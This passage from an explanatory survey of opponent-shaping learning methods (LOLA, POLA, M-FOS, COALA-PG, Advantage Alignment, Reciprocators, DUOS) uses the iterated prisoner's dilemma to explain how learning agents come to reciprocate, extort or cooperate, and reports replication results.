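Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the problem in three tests using memory-one strategies. In the first, each of the five probabilities of cooperating depended on its own number. In the second, raising the number for one situation also lowered the probabilities in the other four. Both versions could represent the same strategies. In the third, a neural network produced the probabilities. The table shows the average probabilities the learners reached over 20 runs, with payoffs proportional to those of the running game.

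| Learning rule and form of strategy | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, separate numbers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, linked numbers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| POLA, separate numbers | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| POLA, linked numbers | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
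| POLA, neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |

LOLA learned tit-for-tat exactly with separate numbers for each situation, but never with linked numbers, even though Zhao and colleagues tuned its step sizes for each test. With linked numbers, it learned to cooperate only in the situation where its partner had exploited it, probably because raising the number for that situation was a quick way to defect in the other four.

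POLA, or proximal LOLA, is their remedy. An ordinary gradient step limits how far the parameters move, while POLA limits how much the agent's behaviour changes. If your current strategy is π¹, POLA looks for the new strategy π that maximises

*V*¹(π, π²′) − β*D*(π¹, π).

Here π²′ is your partner's strategy after its own update of the same kind, which takes your new strategy π into account. *D* measures how differently π¹ and π act, and β sets the penalty for that difference. The expression depends only on what the players do. Zhao and colleagues proved that, if there is a single best solution, two learners that behave identically before the update will also behave identically after it, however a program stores their strategies.

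Finding that solution exactly is usually impossible, so POLA approximates it with many small gradient steps. Its results in the table still vary, but it learned to reciprocate in all three tests. With a neural network, its response difference after rounds in which it had cooperated was 0.54, just above the 1/2 needed to make cooperation worthwhile for a partner who doesn't discount future payoffs.

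Zhao and colleagues also tested networks that could remember the whole history of play. Over ten runs, POLA learners almost always cooperated with each other and mostly defected against a partner that always defected, while LOLA learners often ended in mutual defection. In the Coin Game, POLA learners came close to the highest score two cooperating agents can get. Both results largely held when the learners had to model their partners from observed actions. POLA suits this kind of modelling because a learner can infer from those actions how a partner behaves, but not how the partner's program stores its strategy.

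The main drawback is the amount of simulated play. In the experiment with full histories, each POLA update took 200 small steps, and each step used three batches of 2,000 games, for a total of 1.2 million 50-round games per update.

POLA does not improve on LOLA in every setting. Lee and colleagues entered versions of both in a tournament of nine learning methods, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both had to model their partners, and both had separate parameters for each situation, the form in which LOLA works best. LOLA came second and POLA fifth. Against a naive learner, LOLA averaged 2.90 per round and its partner 2.60, close to the 3 that each player gets from mutual cooperation. POLA averaged 3.75 against the naive learner, which averaged 1.26. LOLA learners also did much better against each other than POLA learners did.

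## Learning that looks beyond one update

LOLA and POLA agents usually anticipate only a partner's next update. Teaching a partner can lower an agent's return at first and raise it only many updates later, so an agent that looks too few updates ahead has no reason to do it. Other methods therefore treat the partner's whole course of learning as one long game and maximise the agent's total return over it.

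### A whole course of learning as one game

The illustration with Alice and Bob shows how much the horizon matters. Bob again starts by cooperating with probability 1/2, whatever happened before, and Alice's response difference *r* starts at 0. Suppose she keeps the same strategy while he makes *m* naive updates with step size η. He then cooperates with probability

*y* = 1/2 + *m*η(2*r* − 1),

and she averages (2 − *r*)*y* − *q* per round, where *q* is her probability of cooperating after he defects. Raising *r* slightly from 0 changes this average at a rate of 5*m*η − 1/2.

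If Alice looks only at the match after Bob's first update, she gains from reciprocating when η is above 1/10. If she counts the present match and the next 20, the rates add up to 1,050η − 10.5. The threshold is then 1/100, so she can gain even if Bob learns ten times more slowly. At η = 0.02, reciprocating lowers her payoff in each of the first five matches, makes no difference in the sixth and raises it in every later one.

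In the long game, a move means choosing a strategy for the next match, and its immediate payoff is the return from that match. If Bob's learning rule stays fixed, Alice is the only one making decisions, so she can use single-agent reinforcement learning methods.

Chris Lu and colleagues took this approach in 2022 with Model-Free Opponent Shaping, or M-FOS. The agent is "model-free" because it learns from the results of play instead of differentiating through a model of its partner's updates. In matrix games, an M-FOS network takes both players' last strategies as input and outputs its own strategy for the next match. It needs a lot of training to do this well. Lee and colleagues trained M-FOS for a tournament with about 4.2 million simulated partners, each of which learned over 100 matches.

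SHAPER (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) uses a single recurrent network whose memory carries over from earlier matches. The network reacts within a match and adjusts between matches, so it needs no separate part for choosing strategies. Khan and colleagues trained it with evolution strategies, which try many random variations of a network's weights and move towards those that score well. FURTHER (Dong-Ki Kim and colleagues, 2022) is designed to influence how other agents behave in the long run. If only long-run behaviour counts, temporary losses have no weight, so a slow learner is as worthwhile to teach as a fast one.

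Unlike LOLA, these methods don't need to know exactly how a partner updates, but they do need to observe many complete learning runs. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, object that M-FOS needs partners it can repeatedly reset to their starting point. Researchers can do this in a simulation, but a rival company would be unlikely to allow it with its own agents.

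### Partners that learn from batches

Reinforcement learners rarely update after a single match, because one match gives too little information about which actions were good. They usually play a batch of matches with the same strategy and average the results. Meulemans and colleagues showed that a teacher who ignores this batching can learn the wrong strategy.

Imagine Alice and Bob playing on *B* boards at once, as in a simultaneous chess display. When a match ends on every board, Bob updates his strategy using all of them, and a new match starts on each. Alice uses the same network everywhere, but it remembers only the history of the board it is playing on. Meulemans and colleagues derived the gradient of her average return over the whole series of matches:

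∇*J* = E [ Σ ∇ log π(*a* | *h*) × (*N*/*B* + *L*) ].

The sum covers every action Alice takes on every board, and E is the average over possible courses of play. π(*a* | *h*) is the probability that she takes action *a* after history *h*, so each term makes an action more likely in proportion to the expression in the last brackets. *N* is what she earns in the rest of the current match on that board. *L* is what she earns in all later matches, averaged over the boards. The method is called COALA-PG, short for co-agent learning-aware policy gradients.

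It differs in three ways from an ordinary policy gradient applied to each board separately:

- It credits an action with later payoffs on every board, because Bob's update changes how he plays on all of them.
- It divides the rest of the current match's payoff by *B*, because an action affects that match on only one board.
- It adds up the terms from all the boards instead of averaging them. A single action shifts Bob's update by only about 1/*B*, so with averaging the lesson would fade away in large batches.

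Suppose there are 16 boards, and Alice could give up 1 point on one of them to reward Bob's cooperation. If she did this on every board, he would learn enough to bring her 3 more points per board in later matches. Rewarding him on one board changes his update by a sixteenth as much, which brings her 3/16 of a point on each of the 16 boards, or 3 points in total. She should therefore cooperate, and COALA-PG gives the action a positive weight of −1/16 + 3/16 = 1/8.

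Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed the M-FOS update from its published code and report that it weights actions by *N* + *L*, without dividing *N* by *B*. In the example the weight is −1 + 3/16, or about −0.81, so Alice learns to defect. An ordinary policy gradient has the same bias. With these numbers, either method gets the sign wrong whenever there are more than three boards. Larger batches make Bob's learning more reliable but make this error worse.

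Meulemans and colleagues tested the methods with the running payoffs on series of 20 matches, each ten rounds long, with 16 boards. Against naive learners, COALA-PG agents learned extortion and earned considerably more than M-FOS agents, which defected from the start. Defection was rare early in a series, and the COALA-PG agents exploited their partners' cooperation towards the end. Exploiting partners late can raise the total payoff over the series because, by the last matches, there is little or no future learning to influence. The original M-FOS experiments on the prisoner's dilemma used exact returns instead of samples, so the bias did not arise, and M-FOS agents reached cooperation.

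The methods also differed in a game where cooperation takes many actions. In CleanUp-lite, two players on a small grid earn 1 for each apple they pick, and apples grow more slowly as a river fills with dirt. Cleaning the river helps both players but leaves the cleaner less time to pick apples. A player can also "zap" the other, which usually freezes them for five steps. Naive learners paired with COALA-PG agents zapped less and cleaned more than their partners. They were exploited in this sense, but they earned more than naive learners paired with agents trained by the other methods.

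COALA-PG follows the gradient of an objective similar to LOLA's in the special case where Alice remembers only the current match and the simulated naive learners start from the current strategies of the agents she faces. The main difference is that COALA-PG counts her return throughout the partner's learning, whereas LOLA counts only her return after the last anticipated update. COALA-PG also needs no second derivatives, because it measures how her actions change the matches from which Bob learns. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that LOLA's derivatives carry more detailed information when the model of the partner is accurate, but this detail can do harm when the model is wrong.

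### Repaying gains and losses

Some methods influence a partner without simulating how it learns. LOQA, which Milad Aghajohari and colleagues introduced in 2024, assumes that a partner chooses an action more often when the expected return is higher. If Alice treats Bob well after he cooperates and badly after he defects, he comes to expect a higher return from cooperating and does it more often. Zhou and colleagues note that LOQA still differentiates through a model of the partner's policy.

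Advantage Alignment, which Juan Duque and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts from a similar assumption but only changes the weight that each action gets in an ordinary policy gradient. A player's advantage in a round is how much better the round turned out for that player than it could expect beforehand, including the effect on later rounds. Let *A*¹ₜ be Alice's advantage in round *t* and *A*²ₜ be Bob's. An ordinary policy gradient weights Alice's action by *A*¹ₜ. Piche and colleagues give the new weight as

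*A*¹ₜ + βγ (γ*A*¹ₜ₋₁ + γ²*A*¹ₜ₋₂ + …) *A*²ₜ,

where γ is the discount factor and β sets how strongly Alice tries to influence Bob. The brackets contain her past advantages, with recent rounds counting most.

If Alice has recently done better than expected, the sum in brackets is positive, so actions gain weight if they help Bob and lose weight if they harm him. If she has done worse than expected, the sum is negative and these effects reverse.

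In the running game, this is enough to start Alice towards tit-for-tat. Suppose both players begin by cooperating half of the time whatever happened before, so each expects 0.5 per round. When Alice cooperates, her average advantage is −0.5 and Bob's is 1. When she defects, hers is 0.5 and his is −1. The table shows the average weights with γ = 0.9 and β = 2. Advantages from before the last round average 0.

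| Last round (Alice first) | Alice's advantage in that round | Weight on cooperating now | Weight on defecting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.5 | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| CD | −1.5 | −2.93 | 2.93 |
| DC | 1.5 | 1.93 | −1.93 |
| DD | −0.5 | −1.31 | 1.31 |

Without the added term, the weights would be −0.5 and 0.5 in every row, and she would learn to always defect. With it, she learns to cooperate if Bob cooperated and to defect if he defected. But if β were below about 1.23, she would still move towards defection after mutual cooperation.

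The Advantage Alignment rule requires no second derivatives, which made it practical for Piche and colleagues to train language models with it. But during training, Alice needs Bob's advantages, which depend on his payoffs. After training she no longer needs them, because her strategy responds only to what she observes. Like LOLA, Advantage Alignment is therefore best suited to agents that one developer trains together.

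With more than two players, the formula in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) multiplies Alice's past advantages by the sum of everyone else's present ones. It doesn't track who caused her gains and losses, so in a group it is much less targeted than direct reciprocity. If Carol has harmed Alice, an action that harms only Bob gets as much extra weight as one that harms only Carol by the same amount.

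Learning that looks beyond one update can improve the outcome when everyone's interests are linked. Duque and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to a simulated economy in which companies could spend money to limit climate change and investors chose which companies to fund. In the original simulation, the outcome hardly changed even when investors cared about almost nothing but environmental scores. The researchers therefore made the spending 70 times more effective at reducing climate risk, which turned the simulation into a social dilemma. Companies and investors trained with Advantage Alignment then ended with more total wealth than ordinary learners, including those with environmental incentives.

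### Making reciprocity rewarding in itself

Zhou and colleagues gave their agents, called Reciprocators, an extra reward for returning good or bad treatment. The method first measures influence, which is how much a player's action changes the other player's expected return compared with the first player's average behavior. For example, if Bob cooperates half the time, cooperating raises Alice's expected payoff by 1 relative to his average behavior, and defecting lowers it by 1.

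A Reciprocator keeps a running balance. After each round, it adds its partner's influence on it and subtracts its own influence on its partner. In the next round, its extra reward is the balance multiplied by its influence on its partner in that round.

Suppose Alice is a Reciprocator, both players are expected to cooperate half of the time, and in the first round Bob cooperates while Alice defects. The balance becomes 1 − (−1) = 2, which means she owes him. In the second round, she gets an extra reward of 2 for cooperating and −2 for defecting. This difference of 4 easily outweighs what she gives up by cooperating. If she cooperates and he defects, the balance returns to 0. If he had instead defected in the first round while she cooperated, the balance would be −2, and she would get the extra reward for defecting.

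Zhou and colleagues paired several kinds of learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using exact returns. The table shows each learner's results against a naive learner, converted to the payoffs of the running game.

| Learner | Its payoff per round | Naive partner's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| LOLA | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| M-FOS | 1.35 | 0.12 |
| Reciprocator | 0.97 | 0.94 |

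M-FOS earned the most, almost entirely at its partner's expense. The Reciprocator and its partner each earned nearly as much as a mutual cooperator. Two Reciprocators averaged 0.94 each, and when a Reciprocator played M-FOS, it earned 0.94 and M-FOS earned 1.02. In the Coin Game, two Reciprocators quickly learned to collect mostly their own coins.

The measure of influence has a weakness because it compares an action with what the other player was expected to do. If Bob is certain to cooperate, his cooperation counts as no influence and no longer adds to the balance. In one run with sampled games, the Reciprocator first reciprocated and taught a naive learner to cooperate. Once that cooperation became predictable, the extra reward faded and the Reciprocator began to exploit its partner. Both then changed their behaviour, reciprocity returned, and the cycle repeated.

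Lee and colleagues had mixed success in reproducing these results. An agent that used the released code shaped its partner in all eight runs, but one that followed the paper's formula did so in none of its eight. Their check on the Coin Game was inconclusive, because two naive learners without a Reciprocator also passed it once. In their tournament, which used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a fast naive learner exploited the Reciprocator, averaging 1.93 to the Reciprocator's 1.08.

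The results with Reciprocators also leave open whether purely selfish agents would learn to reciprocate, because Reciprocators receive an extra reward on top of their own payoff. Zhou and colleagues set the weight of this reward by hand. The fair and efficient learners of McAvoy and colleagues similarly optimize more than their own payoff.

### Tracing influence through a reputation

In a group, Alice's treatment of Bob can affect how Carol treats Alice. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) studied a learner whose actions have this effect through its reputation. In each meeting, a donor decides how much to give, from 0 to 1, and the recipient then publishes a rating of the donor. Other agents can use these ratings when they decide how much to give.

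Alice has to multiply several effects to find out whether a gift to Bob is worthwhile. Suppose each unit given costs the giver 1 and is worth 2 to the recipient, and each extra unit Alice gives raises Bob's rating of her by 1. Her reputation is the average of her last two ratings, so it rises by 1/2. Carol gives 0.8 more for each extra point of reputation, so she gives Alice 0.4 more, which is worth 0.8 to her. This doesn't cover Alice's cost of 1, but if two people respond this way before Bob's rating drops out of the average, she gets back 1.6.

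Many paths of influence are longer. A larger gift from Carol may improve her reputation, then what others give her, how they are rated, and eventually what Alice receives. Lin and colleagues simulate the whole series of meetings as one chain of differentiable steps, so a single backward calculation adds up the effects along every path. The same calculation shows how Alice would benefit from changing the ratings she gives. She doesn't need access to the others' strategies, because she fits a model of each agent to its public actions and ratings.

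Lin and colleagues tested this in a group with one agent that always defected and one whose generosity depended on both its own reputation and its partner's. The learner earned 99% of the payoff in a full-cooperation benchmark. Two of the competing standard methods learned to give almost nothing, whatever the recipient's reputation. When each pair met only once, so that no one could reciprocate directly, the learner earned 79%. Its gifts still depended on reputation, but its ratings no longer depended on what donors did.

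The other agents in these experiments did not learn. The Reciprocity Gradient accounts for how agents react far into the future, but only with the strategies they already have. In the example of Alice and Bob's joint projects, it covers later meetings within a project but not what Bob learns between projects.

### Learning the update rule itself

An M-FOS or SHAPER agent keeps both its strategy and its way of learning inside one trained system. Lee and colleagues separated the two in DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping). A DUOS agent starts with a random strategy for each new partner and updates it after every match, using a trained network instead of a hand-written rule such as gradient ascent.

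After a match, the network receives a summary for the first round and for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each summary gives how often that situation arose, how often the partner then cooperated, how likely DUOS was to cooperate, and DUOS's average payoff. The network also receives DUOS's own payoffs, but not the partner's payoffs, strategy or learning rule. For each situation, it changes the log-odds of cooperating, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by at most 1. An increase of 1 raises the probability of cooperating from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%.

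Lee and colleagues trained the network to maximise DUOS's return over series of up to 100 matches. They used trial and error to avoid differentiating through both players' learning. They added random noise to the changes the network proposed, ran each series four times from the same starting strategies, and reinforced changes that led to higher returns than in the other three runs. At first, copies of DUOS and naive learners each had a weight of 40% in training, while partners that almost always cooperated and partners that almost always defected each had 10%. Later they added opponents trained to exploit DUOS. The network learned from about a million series in total.

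The researchers then tested DUOS in series of 50 matches, each 20 rounds long, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. When DUOS played a naive learner, both cooperated in about half of the rounds at first. By the last match, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%.

A fixed strategy, such as extortion, can also teach a naive learner to cooperate. Lee and colleagues tested whether DUOS's final strategy would have been enough on its own by training the same naive learners against a fixed copy of it.

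| | DUOS keeps updating | DUOS's final strategy from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner's cooperation in the last match | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| DUOS's payoff per round in the last match | 4.39 | 1.37 |
| Naive learner's payoff per round over all matches | 0.90 | 1.15 |

The naive learner's cooperation therefore depended on how DUOS changed its strategy over time. This is good evidence of opponent shaping, though another fixed strategy might have done as well.

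The naive learner also earned less than the 1 per round it could have secured by always defecting. A partner that had found its best reply to a fixed strategy, even an extortionate one, would earn at least that much. But after each match the naive learner takes only one step towards a better reply to the strategy DUOS has just used, and DUOS then changes that strategy. Because its reply is slightly out of date each time, the naive learner earns less than it would under ordinary extortion.

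### How far the DUOS results go

Two copies of DUOS, each starting from a random strategy, cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over a whole series and in 99.8% of rounds in the last match. Rules from different training runs also cooperated with each other. DUOS can therefore exploit a naive learner and still cooperate with another DUOS learner, without being told which one it faces.

However, the training made cooperation between copies easier to learn. Whenever two copies played, Lee and colleagues gave both the average of their payoffs. That average is 3 if both cooperate, 2.5 if one does and 1 if neither does, so cooperating always raises it, and this part of the training no longer posed a dilemma. Averaging is reasonable if the aim is a good rule for many copies of the same agent, since the game is symmetric and a higher average means a higher return for a typical copy. But the result does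 not show that two learners would find cooperation if each were trained only on its own payoff.

DUOS came first in the prisoner's dilemma tournament, averaging 2.18 per round to LOLA's 1.96. It outscored only two of its eight opponents, and its high total depended heavily on the 3.96 it averaged against the naive learner. Without that pairing, its average would have been 1.93, still slightly above LOLA's 1.83. Like tit-for-tat in Axelrod's tournaments, DUOS won on total payoff, but it exploited a weak partner much more severely than tit-for-tat could.

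Lee and colleagues also ran tournaments in four other games. On a scale where 1 is the best score in each game and 0 the worst, DUOS averaged 0.82 over all five, SHAPER 0.71, M-FOS 0.61 and the naive learners 0.39. In chicken and stag hunt, DUOS used the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma and came third and fifth of seven. In chicken, it rarely gave way to SHAPER or M-FOS, and they rarely gave way either, so all three earned very little when they met. DUOS would have come first in chicken if SHAPER had not been in the tournament.

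In the Coin Game, DUOS did no shaping. The game has too many situations to adjust each one separately, so Lee and colleagues used a simpler version of the method. After each episode, its network scaled an ordinary policy-gradient step according to which coins the players had last collected. It could shrink or reverse the step but not enlarge it. The network learned to multiply every step by almost exactly 1, which amounts to naive learning. DUOS came third of five, behind SHAPER and M-FOS. The evidence that a learned update rule can shape its partners is therefore limited to small matrix games.

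Lee and colleagues did not compare DUOS with LOQA or Advantage Alignment in the tournament, because both methods failed their admission checks. LOQA reproduced its published result in one of three runs with the paper's settings and in none of three with the released code's settings. The researchers found no released code for Advantage Alignment in the prisoner's dilemma, so they had to rebuild the method. None of their six runs reproduced the published result, but the fault may lie in the reconstruction, since the original paper does not give the payoffs it used. Lee and colleagues also had to rebuild COALA-PG. Their version learned to exploit naive learners, as Meulemans and colleagues had reported, but did not reproduce the reported cooperation in groups that mix naive and learning-aware agents.

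## What happens when two forward-looking learners meet

COALA-PG, M-FOS and DUOS agents all learned to exploit naive partners, which give in because they keep adjusting to the other agent's behavior. Pairs of LOLA learners, however, mostly cooperated with each other. This is harder to explain, although two extorters both get 0 when they meet. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the result surprised the researchers who first trained LOLA learners.

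Meulemans and colleagues proposed an explanation. Agents learn to extort by playing naive partners, and then give in to each other's extortion.

### From extortion to cooperation

They tested this in the running game with memory-one strategies, exact gradients and 32 random seeds. In each run, a learning-aware agent (one whose updates take its partners' learning into account) maximised its total return over a series of matches, while its naive partner took a gradient step after every match.

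The learning-aware agents learned to extort their partners, even when they started by always defecting. In 64 more runs, the strategies they learned came close to Press and Dyson's formula for extortion, while random strategies did not. An exact match was unlikely because the formula concerns long-run payoffs, and these agents also counted what they earned while the partner was still learning.

The researchers then trained pairs of these extorters against each other, and both moved to cooperation.

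A learning-aware agent with a memory-one strategy changes that strategy only after a series ends. When two such agents meet, neither changes during the series, so there is no learning for the other to influence. Each therefore updates as a naive learner does, treating its partner's strategy as fixed. The agents needed foresight to discover extortion, but they respond to it as naive learners do, and the best reply to an extorter is to cooperate.

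As a simplified example, suppose Alice and Bob both cooperate with probability 5/7 after the other cooperates and never after the other defects. In a long match without discounting, they end up defecting and get 0. But each act of cooperation by either player would lower that player's payoff by 1 and bring back 10/7 on average. Naive learning therefore makes both of them more likely to cooperate after the other defects. Once they sometimes cooperate, it also makes them more likely to return cooperation.

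If the learners take small, equal steps, Wolfe and Plotkin's gradient for reactive strategies determines where they stop. The table shows these stopping points for several extortion factors.

| Extortion factor at the start | Response difference at the start | Final chance of cooperating after cooperation | Final chance of cooperating after defection | Final payoff to each per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
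| 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

In this simple model, two extorters can teach each other to cooperate fully only if neither demands too much. Moderate extorters become generous tit-for-tat players. Those with extortion factors above about 4.6 also become more forgiving, but only until the response difference falls to 1/2. At that point neither player gains by cooperating more, so they stop at partial cooperation.

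Extorters that have stopped learning cannot adapt to each other, so their payoffs stay low when they meet. In the tournament run by Lee and colleagues, M-FOS and SHAPER agents had trained only against naive learners, and their networks no longer changed. Mutual defection gave each agent 1 per round and mutual cooperation gave each 3. When the two met, M-FOS averaged 1.42 and SHAPER 1.35. Against copies of itself, this version of M-FOS scored slightly below the naive learners. A second version trained mostly against naive learners at first, then increasingly against another M-FOS learner. It averaged 2.99 with its training partner, so agents can learn to cooperate if they later train against each other.

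### Why the group includes naive learners

Training in two stages requires someone to decide when to change partners. Meulemans and colleagues also trained learning-aware agents against both kinds of partner at once. These agents learned to cooperate with each other, but a group of only learning-aware agents ended up defecting against each other.

The all-aware group fails because its agents are designed to influence partners that learn during a series, but all of them wait until the end of the series to update. Every update is then a naive one, and naive learning leads to defection from most starting points.

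In a mixed group, an agent's update is a weighted average of two gradients. The gradient from matches with naive learners moves it from defection towards extortion, because reciprocating teaches them to cooperate. The gradient from matches with other learning-aware agents moves it from extortion towards cooperation, because giving in to them increases its reward.

Mutual defection is also no longer an equilibrium in such a group. Suppose all the learning-aware agents always defect. When they play each other, no one cooperates, so how they would respond to cooperation doesn't matter. But the naive learners start with random strategies and sometimes cooperate. If Alice rewards this by cooperating in the next round, they learn to do it more often. Meulemans and colleagues checked the gradient at this point and found that it would raise *p*DC, the probability that she cooperates after she defected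 and her partner cooperated, and leave her other four probabilities unchanged.

In another experiment, learning-aware agents started with a 1% chance of cooperating in every situation. They soon learned to influence naive learners but took longer to cooperate with each other, because playing naive learners gave them no reason to cooperate in the first round. Once the learning-aware agents began to reciprocate, they gave each other that reason, and cooperation between them increased abruptly.

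Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium in the mixed group either. Agents that started with it moved to a slightly different strategy that let them teach naive learners faster. These agents still cooperated fully with each other.

These results are consistent with the folk theorem, under which two players who always defect are in equilibrium at any discount factor. Adding naive partners changes the game because a player can now also gain by influencing what those partners learn to do.

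A related pattern appears in evolution. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), an earlier version of the paper by Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, concludes that extortion cannot be the final outcome of evolution within one population but can help cooperation emerge. But if the two players come from separate populations, extortion can persist in the population that evolves more slowly.

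Two forward-looking learners may fail to reach equal terms if one updates much more slowly than the other. Meulemans and colleagues did not train COALA-PG against LOLA, because they considered the contest unfair. A COALA-PG agent would observe a LOLA learner's whole course of learning many times, while the LOLA learner would never observe the COALA-PG agent update. They expected the COALA-PG agent to extort the LOLA learner as it would a naive one.

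### How far ahead a LOLA learner should look

LOLA learners cooperated without any naive learners in the group. Meulemans and colleagues attribute this to the naive partner that each LOLA learner simulates. The simulated partner starts from the real partner's current strategy and takes one or more naive learning steps. After one small step, it still plays almost as the real partner does, so if the real partner extorts, the LOLA learner's gradient reflects the benefits of both giving in and teaching.

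After many steps, the simulated partner has moved far from the real one and learned to cooperate on unfair terms. The gradient then mostly reflects the gains from extortion, and the learner no longer has a reason to give in.

The researchers trained pairs of LOLA learners that anticipated between 1 and 20 updates, with 64 seeds. Learners that looked a few updates ahead cooperated, but payoffs fell as learners looked further ahead. To check whether the low payoffs came from always defecting, the researchers fixed the strategy of a learner that looked 20 updates ahead and trained a new naive learner against it. The naive learner gave in to unfair cooperation, so the strategy was extortionate. The two LOLA learners had earned little because each was trying to extort the other.

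When two learners looked many steps ahead, both got higher payoffs if their updates were made less forward-looking by adding some of the naive gradient. With 20 steps, the naive gradient had a weight of 0.6 and LOLA's own gradient had a weight of 0.4.

More foresight is therefore not always better, though the problem here is partly that the forecast is wrong. A LOLA learner predicts 20 updates by its partner as if the partner were a naive learner, which it isn't. The error is small after one step but grows large by the 20th. The experiment doesn't show how two learners would behave if they could correctly predict each other's learning over the same period.

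### Agents with a longer memory

Unlike a memory-one agent, which has to use the same strategy against everyone, an agent that remembers a whole series can work out what kind of partner it faces and treat each kind differently. To study this, Meulemans and colleagues trained recurrent neural networks with COALA-PG, again on series of 20 ten-round matches. Each of the four learning-aware agents played a naive learner three quarters of the time. No agent received a label identifying its partner.

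Over five seeds, the agents extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other. They failed to cooperate when the researchers removed the naive learners, as in the experiments with exact gradients. When the same networks trained with the M-FOS update instead, the whole group ended up defecting, because that update underweights an action's effect on later matches. M-FOS agents did cooperate with learning-aware partners that used COALA-PG, and both sides averaged about 0.85 per round.

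The researchers also trained a mixed group in CleanUp-lite, the game of picking apples and cleaning a river. An untrained agent could not learn the game within a series of five matches, so each naive learner started as a copy of one of the learning-aware agents. COALA-PG agents earned more with each other than agents trained by the other model-free methods. They also shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less, even compared with COALA-PG agents that had trained only with naive learners. This is evidence that mixed training also produces cooperation when cooperating takes a sequence of actions.

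Lee and colleagues' rebuilt COALA-PG, however, fell far short of the reported mixed-group result in the prisoner's dilemma. It scored 0.035 on their measure of how much of that result they had recovered, and they had required at least 0.5. Another attempt with the original number of optimiser steps also failed. The problem may lie in their reconstruction. But the reconstruction did reproduce the extortion of naive learners, so the mixed-group result may also be harder to obtain or depend on details that the original paper leaves out.

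### Naive within a match, forward-looking across matches

The method of Meulemans and colleagues needs two kinds of agent, one that updates after every match and one that updates only after a series of matches. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, argue that the same agent can play both roles if it can learn in context, adapting to what it observes during a match while its network's weights stay the same.

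Suppose Bob's network has learned to find out how its partner plays and then give the best reply. During a match of 100 rounds, he notices that Alice is more likely to cooperate after he does, so he cooperates more. On this short time scale he behaves like a naive learner, and Alice can exploit him. If she plays the extortionate strategy with factor 3 and he takes 20 rounds to adapt, with both earning 0 in that time, she earns about 103 in the remaining 80 rounds and he earns about 34.

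Alice doesn't need a special update to discover this. Bob adapts within the match, so her ordinary return for the match includes the benefit of teaching him. When she updates her weights after the match to raise that return, she learns to influence his adaptation. Bob learns to influence hers in the same way. Each agent is therefore naive within a match and forward-looking from one match to the next, although neither anticipates how the other's weights will change.

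Weis and colleagues trained such agents on the running game in matches of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its matches against another learning agent and half against partners with fixed memory-one strategies, whose five probabilities were random numbers between 0 and 1. The learning agents had to infer from play whom they were facing.

The researchers used A2C, a standard policy-gradient method, and Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which they introduced in the paper. A PPI agent trains a network to predict the actions, observations and rewards in a match. Before each move, it uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds after each possible action. It then raises the odds of the better action by about 1% for each extra point of estimated return. The network later learns to predict this improved play, and these small changes add up over 30 rounds of retraining.

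With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other in the mixed pool, over ten seeds. Weis and colleagues then changed the conditions in two ways:

- They told each agent at the start of a match whether its partner was another learner and, if not, what its five probabilities were.
- They removed the partners with fixed strategies, so that learners met only each other.

The learners ended in mutual defection both when they knew their partner's strategy from the start and when there were no fixed strategies to play against. An agent that knows its partner's strategy doesn't need to infer it, and can learn a separate way of playing against other learners, which then develops as it would between naive learners. Without the fixed strategies, nothing rewards an agent for adapting during a match, so the other learner has no adaptation to influence.

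*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) reports a different effect of recognition. Zero-determinant strategies normally give way to less coercive ones in evolving populations, but they can be stable and keep exploiting others if they recognise each other. These players already have strategies that benefit from recognition, whereas Weis and colleagues' learners have to discover how to treat each other.

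### Testing each step

Weis and colleagues also trained agents for each step separately. They first trained a PPI agent only against the random fixed strategies. Within each match, it moved to the best reply to the strategy it faced.

Next, they froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. With PPI, the new agent earned about 0.9 per round, more than its partner but slightly less than mutual cooperation would have yielded. With A2C, it earned about 1.25. The A2C agent played irregularly during a match, and the researchers suggest that it had found a complicated way to exploit its particular partner rather than using simple extortion.

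Finally, two extorters trained against each other. The PPI agents moved towards cooperation, both during matches and from one weight update to the next. The A2C agents did so at first, but in some of the five runs they later returned to mutual defection. A2C agents did reach cooperation in the mixed pool, so continued practice against varied partners may help keep cooperation stable.

These separate steps matter because the results of the first two changes, identifying partners and removing the fixed strategies, also fit Kreps and his co-authors' explanation of cooperation in matches of known length. Some of the random strategies in the pool reciprocate strongly enough to reward cooperation, and a learner could do well by passing for one of them. A learner can't do this once partners are identified, and removing the pool removes the reciprocators, so this explanation also predicts defection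 in both cases.

The PPI extorters are better evidence that cooperation can arise through extortion, because they moved towards cooperation while training only against each other, with no reciprocators from the pool to imitate. The A2C agents' results are less clear, so the evidence for the complete chain comes mainly from a single new algorithm. Independent confirmation would be valuable because several of the researchers also worked on the study by Meulemans and colleagues, and an attempt to replicate the mixed-group result failed.

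### How much depends on the set-up

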